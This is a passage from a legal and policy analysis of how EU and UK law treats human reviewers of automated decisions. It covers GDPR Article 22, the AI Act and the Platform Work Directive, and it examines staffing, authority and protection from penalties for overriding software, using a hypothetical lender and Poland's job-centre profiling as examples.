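Most such approvals fall outside Article 22. Renaming a file or testing code is not a decision about a person, and rescheduling a customer's appointment by an hour would rarely have a significant effect. The UK's rules have a similar threshold, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). An agent that rejects job applicants, closes bank accounts or stops benefits can easily meet that threshold.

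Under the AI Act, an agent that an employer uses to sort job applications is likely to be high-risk, so its overseers will be entitled to the necessary support once the duties apply. A general programming assistant is usually not high-risk, even if its user has to approve actions quickly.

Where Article 22 may apply, a person can approve every step an agent takes without deciding the case. An agent might retrieve a loan applicant's records, calculate a score, draft a refusal and send it, with a separate approval for each step. The approver could find every step unobjectionable without considering whether the applicant should get the loan. For the human involvement to be meaningful, someone has to look at the refusal as a whole, with the relevant data, before the agent sends it. If the agent instead puts 50 refusals into one action, approving it with a single click cannot amount to a review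 of 50 people's cases.

It therefore makes sense to spend the approver's time on the actions with significant consequences. If only 30 of the agent's 2,304 daily actions decide something important about a person, one reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each and finish in six hours. The agent can take the other actions without approval, within limits the organisation sets in advance, though some of these actions may need checks for other reasons, such as security.

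Actions have to be sorted by their effects, even when they look like record-keeping. If another program blocks the accounts of inactive customers overnight, for example, changing a customer's status to "inactive" is the decision to cut off their access to their money.

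## Protection of reviewers from pressure and punishment

A reviewer may have the authority, competence and time to correct a wrong decision but still confirm it for fear that an override could harm their career. Regulators want organisations to remove this fear, but their guidance is not binding. EU law protects some employees who challenge their employer, but generally not a loan reviewer who overrides the software.

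### What an override can cost

Dismissal is the most serious punishment a reviewer can face. An employer can also discipline a reviewer, for example with a formal warning. Both usually leave a record that a court can examine. A poor performance rating is harder to challenge, because the reviewer may lose a bonus or a promotion without any document mentioning overrides.

Extra paperwork makes every override more burdensome, including correct ones. In the ten minutes it takes to write a justification, the lender's reviewer could handle about four other files, so each override makes the day's quota harder to meet.

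An organisation may also blame reviewers for mistaken overrides but not for mistaken acceptances. The lender does this, because its ranking counts overrides that prove wrong and ignores refusals that should have been loans. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a proposed refusal is wrong with probability p. Let c be what a mistaken override costs the reviewer, and a what a mistaken acceptance costs them. The expected cost is (1 − p) × c for overriding and p × a for confirming, so overriding is better for the reviewer only if

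p > c / (a + c).

If the penalty for both mistakes is the same, the reviewer should override as soon as the refusal seems more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is nine times as large, they have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the refusal is wrong. At the lender, the penalty for confirming a wrong refusal, a, is zero, so the probability that the refusal is wrong, p, would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Even a reviewer who is 99 per cent sure that an applicant deserves the loan is safer confirming the refusal, though some will override anyway out of conscience.

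The lender may not have intended this. Its records show when a borrower defaults after an override, but not when a refused applicant would have repaid, so the lender would have to go looking for refusals that reviewers were wrong to accept.

Defaults are also a poor measure of judgment. Suppose a reviewer grants 20 loans that the software recommended refusing, each with a 90 per cent chance of repayment, which the lender considers good enough. If repayments are independent, the chance that all 20 borrowers repay is only about 12 per cent. A reviewer who judged every file correctly will therefore probably have at least one default counted as a mistake in the ranking.

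The lender may lose more on a bad loan than by turning down a good one. That is a legitimate reason for caution, but it doesn't justify treating wrong refusals as harmless. The lender can build that caution into its lending criteria, which apply to both the software and the reviewer.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014, Polish job centres began using an algorithm to categorise unemployed people, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how staff held a computer-based interview with each person and placed them in one of three categories. The category affected what help the person could get. Their earlier article, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and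 deprived them of a right of appeal. A person in the wrong category therefore depended heavily on the employee who interviewed them.

Staff could change the category the algorithm chose, although the rules made this difficult. They accepted its choice in 99.4 per cent of cases.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so such a low figure need not mean that the algorithm was accurate or that staff trusted it. They attributed the reluctance to the policy itself and to how the job centres worked. Their analysis draws on interviews, documents and statistics, and covers electronic surveillance, the role of managers and working conditions.

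The Dutch Data Protection Authority used the Polish case in its draft guidance of March 2025. According to the handbook for job centre staff, the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. One adviser who had taken part in the pilot recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

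The warning, as the adviser remembered it, did not mention dismissal or pay. Having to justify a correction to a ministry was apparently enough to deter at least some employees. But one recollection from a pilot does not show how many employees heard such a warning. The Dutch authority's example gives fear of punishment as the reason there were few corrections. That is simpler than the original study's explanation, and according to the example's own footnote, the trainer's information was only partly responsible.

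Another study of the Polish algorithm, *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the circumstances in which they work. This matters when an organisation chooses a remedy, because training against automation bias may help an employee who trusts the software too much, but it won't help one who knows the profile is wrong and is afraid to change it.

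Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. An adviser might, for example, record an answer so that the software assigns the category the adviser considers right. The override log would not include these changes, so the 0.6 per cent understates staff's influence. But an organisation can hardly rely on hidden workarounds as proof of meaningful human involvement, and they help only people whose adviser is willing to bend the rules.

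### What regulators ask for

The UK ICO's guidance on AI says reviewers should have the authority to override the system and be "confident that they will not be penalised for so doing". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes almost the same words from April of that year. The current guidance adds that policies and training alone cannot create this confidence, which also requires a supportive organisational culture. A promise in the lender's handbook would therefore not be enough if reviewers have watched colleagues lose their bonuses after overriding the system.

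The line may be changed or removed. The ICO is reviewing its existing guidance because of the UK's 2025 reform, according to a notice on its page *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, and the AI guidance still cites the article that the reform replaced. The March 2026 draft on when a decision is solely automated requires discretion and authority but does not mention penalties. The ICO's draft chapter on safeguards does not mention them either, although it refers readers to the AI guidance for more on human oversight.

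Spain's AEPD treats independence as a separate criterion and asks whether anyone inside or outside the organisation is pressuring the reviewer not to dispute decisions. Money already spent on a system can also discourage people from questioning it. The AEPD mentions caps on disputed decisions, as well as harm to the person who disputes a decision "or others". If the lender cut the whole team's bonus whenever one reviewer's override went wrong, colleagues would have a reason to discourage overrides even if managers said nothing.

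The AEPD puts diligence under the same heading and expects assurances that reviewers do their work properly, so independence in this sense is compatible with supervision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority similarly wrote that organisations should not punish a reviewer for making a mistake, but that incorrect decisions can have consequences for the reviewer and that the controller should be able to check the quality of reviews. It warned that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, depending on how the organisation carries it out and explains it. Training should tell reviewers explicitly that they can reject an output without negative consequences. The Polish trainer reportedly told staff the opposite.

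The authority also wants the organisation to keep ultimate responsibility for the process. It cites researchers' warnings that reviewers may be blamed for harm caused by a badly designed system or by the decision to use it at all. According to the summary by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, respondents to its consultation asked how to prevent this. One option in the draft is to have several people share a decision, so that no single reviewer is solely responsible for it.

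### Correcting poor reviewers without deterring overrides

An employer that never acts against a careless reviewer fails the people whose cases that reviewer handles. But it is difficult to act on bad work without making overrides risky for reviewers, and the Dutch draft does not explain how consequences differ from punishment.

A lender can start by counting both kinds of mistake. The table compares the two reviewers from the earlier trial with a third who never overrides anything. That trial had 20 faulty refusals among 200.

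| Reviewer | Mistaken overrides | Mistaken acceptances | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 14 faulty and 6 sound refusals | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Reverses 2 faulty and 18 sound refusals | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The lender's ranking counts only mistaken overrides, so the reviewer who never overrides would rank first. If the ranking counted all mistakes, that place would go to the reviewer who caught 14 faulty refusals.

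Counting total mistakes works here because the lender planted so many errors. In ordinary work, only 3 per cent of refusals are wrong, or six in 200. At the same success rates, the best reviewer would catch about four of them and reverse about six sound refusals, making roughly eight mistakes, against six for the colleague who never overrides. More than half of the best reviewer's overrides would be mistaken. The lender should therefore measure separately how many faulty refusals a reviewer catches and how many sound ones they reverse. Management should decide how many mistaken loans to accept for each wrong refusal corrected, and shouldn't do so by quietly penalising reviewers.

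For live cases, the lender could have a second person reassess a random sample of confirmations and overrides without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The second person should use only the information available when the first decision was made, since a later default does not prove that approving the loan was a mistake.

Reviewers should have to give reasons for accepting an output as well as for overriding one. Under the ICO's AI guidance, they should be able to explain either decision. Under its audit toolkit, organisations should log overrides "including the reasons why", but an organisation that did only this would make overriding more work than accepting. The toolkit's next control covers human review decisions more generally. Writing full reasons for 200 files a day would take too long, but the software could pick ten files at random, after the reviewer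 has decided them, and request an explanation whatever the outcome.

In its toolkit, the ICO also expects a way to re-review or overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". The lender can then correct the applicants' cases first and deal with the reviewer separately. Feedback and training are the obvious response to honest mistakes. Discipline makes sense for someone who doesn't open the files, invents reasons or discriminates, whether or not their decisions agree with the software. If a reviewer still cannot tell good refusals from bad ones after training, the lender could move them to other work at the same pay. Reviewers might still see this as a punishment, but someone who confirmed every software decision would face it too.

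The ICO expects the reviewers who run these checks to be independent, with reporting lines reflected in both their job descriptions and the organisation's structure. For example, a lender could have them report to its compliance department instead of to a manager whose bonus depends on how quickly applications go through.

### What binding law protects

The closest model in the GDPR is Article 38(3), which protects data protection officers. An organisation may not instruct these officers on how to carry out their tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The Article 29 Working Party, in its guidelines on data protection officers, counted a delayed promotion or a withheld benefit as a penalty, and thought even a threat could be enough. An equivalent rule for reviewers would probably cover the lender's ranking.

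But Article 38(3) does not cover reviewers. The lender could not solve this by making its reviewer the data protection officer, because the officer would then have to monitor their own decisions, and Article 38(6) prohibits such conflicts of interest.

A lawyer for the lender could make the weak argument that the legislature knew how to write a protection clause and chose not to write one for reviewers, but Article 22 doesn't specify who reviews a decision before it takes effect. A better argument is that a data protection officer monitors the organisation, whereas a reviewer decides on its behalf and has to follow its lending criteria. This explains why a reviewer cannot be free from instructions, but not why an employer should be able to penalise a reviewer who has applied those criteria honestly.

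The 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states must put into national law, protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive bans many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, withheld promotion and negative performance assessments. If an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

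An override is not such a report. A reviewer who reverses a refusal because the software misread a salary is correcting one decision, not accusing the lender of breaking the law. But if the reviewer told the lender's whistleblowing office that staff lose their bonuses for disagreeing with the software and that the reviews are therefore a sham, that could well be a report of a breach of Article 22. The reviewer would need only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

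The directive's coverage can depend on timing. Suppose a reviewer gets a poor rating in March for too many overrides, reports the practice in April and loses the job in May. The directive would help with the dismissal but not the rating, because the reviewer had not yet reported anything in March. The extension to the AI Act adds little for now, since the lender cannot breach its duty to support overseers before that duty applies in December 2027.

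Each EU country has its own ordinary dismissal law, but these laws generally require an employer to have a valid reason. Using a power granted in the job description is a poor reason for dismissal, so the lender would more likely cite poor performance and use its ranking as evidence. The reviewer would then have to persuade the court that the ranking measures the wrong thing. Many people lack this protection. In Germany, the main statute on unfair dismissal generally applies only after six months in the job and in businesses with more than ten employees. Letting a temporary worker's contract expire also does not count as dismissal.

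Dismissal law also does not protect a reviewer who keeps the job but loses the bonus. Germany's Civil Code forbids employers to disadvantage employees for lawfully exercising their rights, but a court probably would not treat an override as the reviewer's own right, because it is part of the work the reviewer does for the employer. EU law expressly protects people who override automated decisions in platform work, but the lender's business is not platform work.

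### Does fear take away authority?

An applicant might still be able to use the reviewer's fear against the lender without any protection clause:

1. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision.
2. Authority means a real possibility of changing it, as well as permission.
3. A reviewer whose employer punishes overrides has no such possibility.
4. The decision is therefore solely automated, and Article 22 applies.

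The first two premises rest on regulators' guidance, so a court could reject them. Even people who accept the guidance could dispute the third. A frightened reviewer can still change the outcome, just as a judge who fears bad press can still acquit, and we normally hold people responsible for choices they make under pressure.

The two cases differ because the fear comes from different sources. Bad press does not come from whoever gave the judge the power to decide, whereas the lender both grants reviewers the power to override and penalises them for using it. Its conduct therefore amounts to an instruction not to override. An employer that tells reviewers they may override, then dismisses everyone who does, has not granted them that power. Advocate General Pikamäe's opinion in SCHUFA gives this some support, because it considered whether a bank's practices, as well as its rules, left the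 bank any discretion.

This reply gets weaker as the penalty gets milder. Ten minutes of paperwork is a nuisance but doesn't prohibit an override. The lender's ranking falls in between, since it penalises only mistaken overrides. A reviewer can safely correct a monthly salary that the software took for an annual one, because nobody will call the correction a mistake. Lending to the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital is a matter of judgment and could end in a default. The ranking therefore limits the reviewer's authority to obvious errors, which excludes most of the cases in which human judgment might help.

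Another objection is that fear depends on the reviewer. One who is about to retire may ignore the ranking, while a colleague with a new mortgage obeys it. It would be odd if whether the same refusal counted as a human or an automated decision depended on which of them handled it. A court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable person in the job would expect to happen after an override. The bonus rules, past warnings and instructions from managers would be evidence, and a data protection authority can demand all of them.

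The lender could also test whether fear of the ranking keeps reviewers from reversing refusals. It could give them 200 old files, with the usual time per file, and assure them that their decisions will not affect the ranking. If they reverse six refusals in the trial but only one in a normal day's work on similar files, the ranking is the likely reason.

The hardest case is a reviewer who reads the file carefully and agrees with the refusal sincerely, not out of fear. If the reviewer would still have confirmed the refusal had they disagreed with it, the review could not have changed the result. Such a review should fail the regulators' test, because authority is the power to change the decision, whether or not the reviewer wants to use it in a given case.

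The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its research on recruitment, contrasts a person who can exercise real influence and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter the decision with one who applies the system's output without meaningful consideration. A reviewer who studies a file and disagrees with the refusal, but confirms it out of fear, fits neither description neatly. The reviewer considered the case but lacked the influence that the ICO's first description requires, so the involvement is probably not meaningful.

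One of the ICO's case studies suggests that an applicant may not need to prove that a reviewer feared punishment. A recruiting manager was trained to review every candidate's score, but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO classed these rejections as solely automated without asking why the manager had only glanced, which could have been because of workload, laziness or fear of the boss. Evidence of punishment would still help an applicant when the reviewer did read the file, because nothing else would show that the reading made no difference.

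The argument is therefore strong against an employer that reliably punishes reviewers for overrides, but weak against one that only makes overrides inconvenient. The courts did not test this argument in the Uber and AMAS judgments.

Even if the case succeeds, it protects the applicant and not the reviewer. The reviewer is not a party to it, so their poor rating would stand. The lender might even decide that full automation under the contract exception is cheaper than reforming its ranking, and abolish the reviewer's job.

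## The Platform Work Directive, which names staffing and protection

People who oversee the software at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo can have stronger rights than the lender's reviewer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires these companies to have enough people to oversee their software and protects those people from punishment for doing their job. But a directive takes effect through national laws, and most member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for passing them.

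### Whom the directive covers

The directive applies to "digital labour platforms", wherever they have their headquarters, if people do the work in the EU. A company is a digital labour platform if it meets four conditions:

- It provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, for example through an app.
- It does so at a customer's request.
- Organising individuals' paid work is a necessary and essential part of the service.
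- It uses automated systems to monitor those individuals, or to take or support significant decisions about them.

Ride-hailing and food delivery apps meet these conditions, and a website that hands out translation jobs can too. A holiday rental site does not, because its main purpose is sharing assets. The lender does not either, because it sells loans and does not organise anyone's work for customers.

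EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021), the Commission's explanation of its original proposal, estimates that nine in ten platforms classified the people working through them as self-employed. The directive's rules on data and human oversight cover these people as well as employees. Article 11, on explanations and reviews, has an exception for self-employed people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms. According to the memorandum, that regulation does not apply to platforms that count as transport services, so the exception probably matters more to freelance designers than to drivers.

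The directive covers decisions that software supports as well as those it takes. A platform may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a human made the decision, but it still has to comply with the directive. Platforms therefore have less to gain from pretending that somebody reviewed a case.

### Article 10(2), clause by clause

Article 10(1) requires platforms to oversee how individual decisions affect the people who work through the platforms, and to evaluate these effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. Article 10(2) sets out what the people who carry out this oversight and evaluation need.

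First, the platform must ensure "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight and evaluation. The directive doesn't set a staffing level, a minimum time per case or the number of decisions staff must examine. Suppose a delivery platform's software makes 5,000 automated pay deductions a day, and the oversight team checks 60 of them at 20 minutes each. The checks take 1,200 minutes, so if each person has 384 productive minutes a day, the platform needs four people. But an authority could object that 60 checks are too few to reveal a pattern of errors, and the platform could reply that 10 minutes per check would be enough. Both could base their arguments on the word "effective", which doesn't settle how many people the platform needs.

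Second, the people in charge of oversight and evaluation must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". This requirement puts much of the Article 29 Working Party's test into legislation. An analyst who can report a wrongful deduction but can't reverse it, or have it reversed, lacks the authority the clause requires.

Third, the platform may not dismiss these people, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly "where they exercise their functions". The clause also covers the equivalent of dismissal, which could include ending a freelance reviewer's contract. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to cover a lost bonus or a poor rating, which ordinary dismissal law often does not reach. If the lender were a platform and its reviewer belonged to the oversight staff, the lender's ranking would be hard to defend.

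Recital 47, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)762* (2024), describes protection from adverse treatment "for exercising their functions". This points to a narrower meaning than "where" might suggest on its own, which is that a platform can't dismiss oversight staff for any reason while they hold the job. A platform could therefore still dismiss someone who invents reasons without opening the files. It would find it harder to justify disciplining someone who took 20 minutes over a case with a five-minute target, because reading the case is part of the function.

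### What changed after 2021

The Commission's proposal of December 2021, reproduced in a Council of the EU document, already included staffing, competence and protection, but it protected employees only from adverse treatment "for overriding automated decisions or suggestions for decisions". An employee who lost a promotion after writing a critical evaluation would have had to argue that the evaluation counted as an override. The final text protects employees in carrying out their whole function and moves the reference to overriding into the clause on authority.

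| | 2021 proposal | Final directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the staff | Monitoring the impact of decisions | Effective oversight and evaluation of that impact |
| Authority | No express mention of overriding | Includes overriding automated decisions |
| Protection | For overriding decisions or suggestions | For exercising the function |
| Ending or suspending an account | No rule that a human must decide | A human must decide |
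| Reply to a request for review | One week, or up to two for smaller firms | Two weeks |

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs had recommended requiring human involvement in every termination by adding fully automated terminations to the proposal's list of prohibited practices, alongside the analysis of workers' emotions. The legislature adopted the substance but put the rule in Article 10(5), in the article on oversight. That placement now matters to the people who make termination decisions.

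### Does the protection cover the person who signs a deactivation?

Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any equally harmful decision. The rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. A lender that fails to prove human involvement may still be able to rely on an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, but a platform in that position has broken the rule.

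The rule also covers temporary suspensions. If software flags possible fraud at night, the platform needs someone on duty to decide whether to block the driver. Recital 46 defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments, so the number of decisions could be large. Many of them may also need correcting. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared.

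Yet Article 10(5) requires only a human being and does not repeat the guarantees of Article 10(2). Article 11 repeats some of them. It gives workers a contact person with whom they can discuss a decision. This contact person must have competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't guarantee them protection. Workers can also request a review and must get a written reply within two weeks. The article is titled "Human review" but doesn't describe the person who carries out the review.

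| Person | Sufficient staff | Competence, training and authority | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversees and evaluates (Article 10(2)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decides on a deactivation (Article 10(5)) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contact person (Article 11(1)) | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Reviews a decision on request (Article 11(2)) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

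Suppose the delivery platform's software proposes deactivating a courier, and an employee rejects the proposal and loses a bonus as a result. The platform can argue that Article 10(2) does not protect the employee, because oversight under Article 10(1) concerns the impact of decisions, and people who take a decision are not overseeing its impact. Recitals 47 and 48 deal with oversight and terminations separately. Article 11 also shows that the legislature could repeat part of the list in Article 10(2) and leave out the rest.

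The platform can also argue from the drafting history that the final text does not protect people who override a suggested deactivation. The 2021 text expressly protected people who overrode "suggestions", but the final text mentions only automated decisions. Software can only suggest deactivations, because a human must decide on them.

The employee can reply that Article 10(1) covers individual decisions that software supports, including a deactivation the software has proposed. Staff can override a decision only in an individual case, so the oversight function must include work on such cases. The absence of the word "suggestions" proves little, because the final text extended protection to everything the oversight staff do and gives overriding only as an example of their authority. On the platform's reading, the platform could punish the 30 people who deal with couriers' accounts every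 day while protecting only two analysts who write a report every other year.

The employee has the better argument when the job is to check what the software proposes, because that person both oversees the software and makes the decision. The argument is weaker for a manager who ends a courier's contract after a restaurant complains, with no software involved. Until a court decides, a national legislature could remove the doubt with one sentence of legislation.

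The Directive also leaves open how much the human has to do. An employee who signs every proposed deactivation without reading it has arguably not taken a decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was applying the GDPR when it rejected symbolic reviews at Uber, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to the Directive.

### Who enforces the rules

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the directive "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". The fine ceiling is the same as for breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform risks a larger fine for understaffed oversight than a deployer does for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act. The authority can compare the number of staff with their workload and doesn't have to prove that any particular decision was solely automated.

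The protection of staff is harder to place in this system. Having enough people to check how a platform uses workers' data is plausibly a data protection matter, but an oversight employee's lost bonus looks more like a labour dispute. The directive leaves other penalties to national law and requires the different authorities to cooperate.

The employee may also have trouble proving why they were punished. Under Article 23, if a courier shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. This rule covers people who perform platform work, which an oversight employee in the head office usually does not do. The employee therefore has a right to protection but usually cannot rely on this rule to enforce it.

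### Four countries met the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia transposed the directive on time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, summarised in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on platform workers' employment status. Unions warned that some countries planned to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska's (2026) EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

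Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) reports that Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had called on the government to present one. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged member states to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for transposing the Whistleblower Directive late.

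The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A reviewer at a delivery platform in Berlin can't yet sue under Article 10(2), although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The GDPR applies to the platform in the meantime.

Article 28 lets countries go further than the directive by setting more specific rules on Articles 9 to 11, through law or collective agreement. A union and a delivery company could, for example, agree on a minimum of 15 minutes to review each deactivation. Haász mentions no staffing level or additional protection for reviewers in the four countries' laws. A country would satisfy the directive by copying Article 10(2), so many laws will probably be just as vague about numbers.

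### Two inferences from silence

The directive makes it harder to be sure what the GDPR and the AI Act require, because neither contains an equivalent of Article 10(2). The GDPR has no provision on staffing or protection for reviewers. On these points, the AI Act requires only that overseers have "necessary support", which it does not define.

One inference is that the omission is deliberate. The legislature wrote staffing and protection into law where it wanted them, so a court should not add them elsewhere. Two of the directive's recitals support this argument. Recital 38 describes additional measures and a "higher level of protection" than the GDPR's, and recital 48 presents the rule on human decisions as an addition to the GDPR. In 2021 the Commission also called the staffing and protection duties "distinct" from those under Article 22. If Article 22 already required all this, the directive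 would have added very little.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, also supports this inference. When a user complains that a platform has wrongly removed a post, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means. The Act sets no staffing level for these complaints and does not protect the staff from punishment. But platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish the human resources they devote to moderation, broken down by language. The legislature therefore treats requiring qualified staff, requiring platforms to disclose how many they have, and requiring enough of them as separate choices.

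The Digital Services Act also weakens the argument that "support" in the AI Act includes staff. It lists the human resources for moderation in one point and the moderators' qualifications, training and support in the next, so "support" there seems to mean help for people already in the job. This is only modest evidence, because that list describes the contents of a report, while the AI Act describes what overseers need to do their work.

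The silence is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice in the AI Act than in the GDPR. The GDPR dates from 2016, five years before the Commission proposed the wording of Article 10(2), so its legislature cannot have considered and rejected that wording. The GDPR does give data protection officers resources and protection, but their job is different. The same two institutions adopted the AI Act in June 2024, four months before they adopted the directive. They had the Commission's wording while they negotiated the act, and they wrote "support" instead.

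The opposite inference is that the directive spells out what effective oversight already requires. Nobody can oversee decisions effectively if they don't have enough time or would lose their job for overriding one. The legislature may have made this explicit for platforms because they manage millions of people through software, without meaning to allow sham oversight elsewhere. The Commission wrote in its memorandum that the new rights would "build on and extend" the safeguards in the GDPR and the proposed AI Act. This wording fits both inferences, since "build on" favours this one and "extend" favours the first.

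The final recitals also omit the 2021 sentence that described the duties as "distinct" from Article 22. This removes one obstacle to the second inference, though recital 38 still refers to additional measures.

The two inferences conflict less than they seem to. Article 10(2) requires every platform to have oversight staff, whereas a lender under Article 22 need not employ any reviewers, because it may automate its decisions if an exception applies. The first inference is therefore right that the GDPR contains no general staffing duty. But a lender that claims a human decided has to show that the human's part was real, and a 2.4-minute review is no better as evidence of this just because the directive doesn't mention lenders. On time and staff, the second inference is therefore sound insofar as it concerns evidence of human involvement.

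It works less well for protection. Article 22 gives rights to the applicant, not the reviewer. A reviewer who lost a bonus would need a provision such as the last sentence of Article 10(2) to bring a claim.

The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers "support," while the Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources." The difference counts against reading a fixed duty to hire into the AI Act, but it doesn't show that a deployer may leave overseers without the time to do their task. It is harder to read protection from dismissal into "support."

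Suppose the delivery platform and the lender both allow 2.4 minutes per case and use a ranking that penalises mistaken overrides. In a country that has transposed the directive, an authority could fine the platform for having too few people, and a reviewer who counts as oversight staff could challenge the ranking. At the lender, an applicant could use the same facts to argue that the refusal was solely automated, but a reviewer would have no claim comparable to the platform reviewer's.

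### Proposals for all workplaces

The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor and assess work). On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the responsible Commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped for adoption in early December. The Commission would be adopting only a proposal, which the Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate. The EESC (2026), an advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, had already set out a roadmap for AI and algorithmic management in a March opinion.

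Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to apply the directive's lessons to ordinary employment. They cite a survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management. Their proposals include risk assessments before and during use, a right to independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They also point out that an employer can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets.

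The lender ranks its reviewers on speed and mistaken overrides. If it uses software to do this, the reviewer is also a worker under algorithmic management, and such an Act might let the reviewer challenge the ranking or the quota of 200 files. But a copy of Article 10(2) would protect the people who oversee the software that manages staff, such as someone in the personnel department who corrects an unfair ranking. It would not cover a reviewer who overrides a loan refusal, because that decision is about a customer. To protect that reviewer, the legislature would have to extend the guarantee to people who review automated decisions about anyone.
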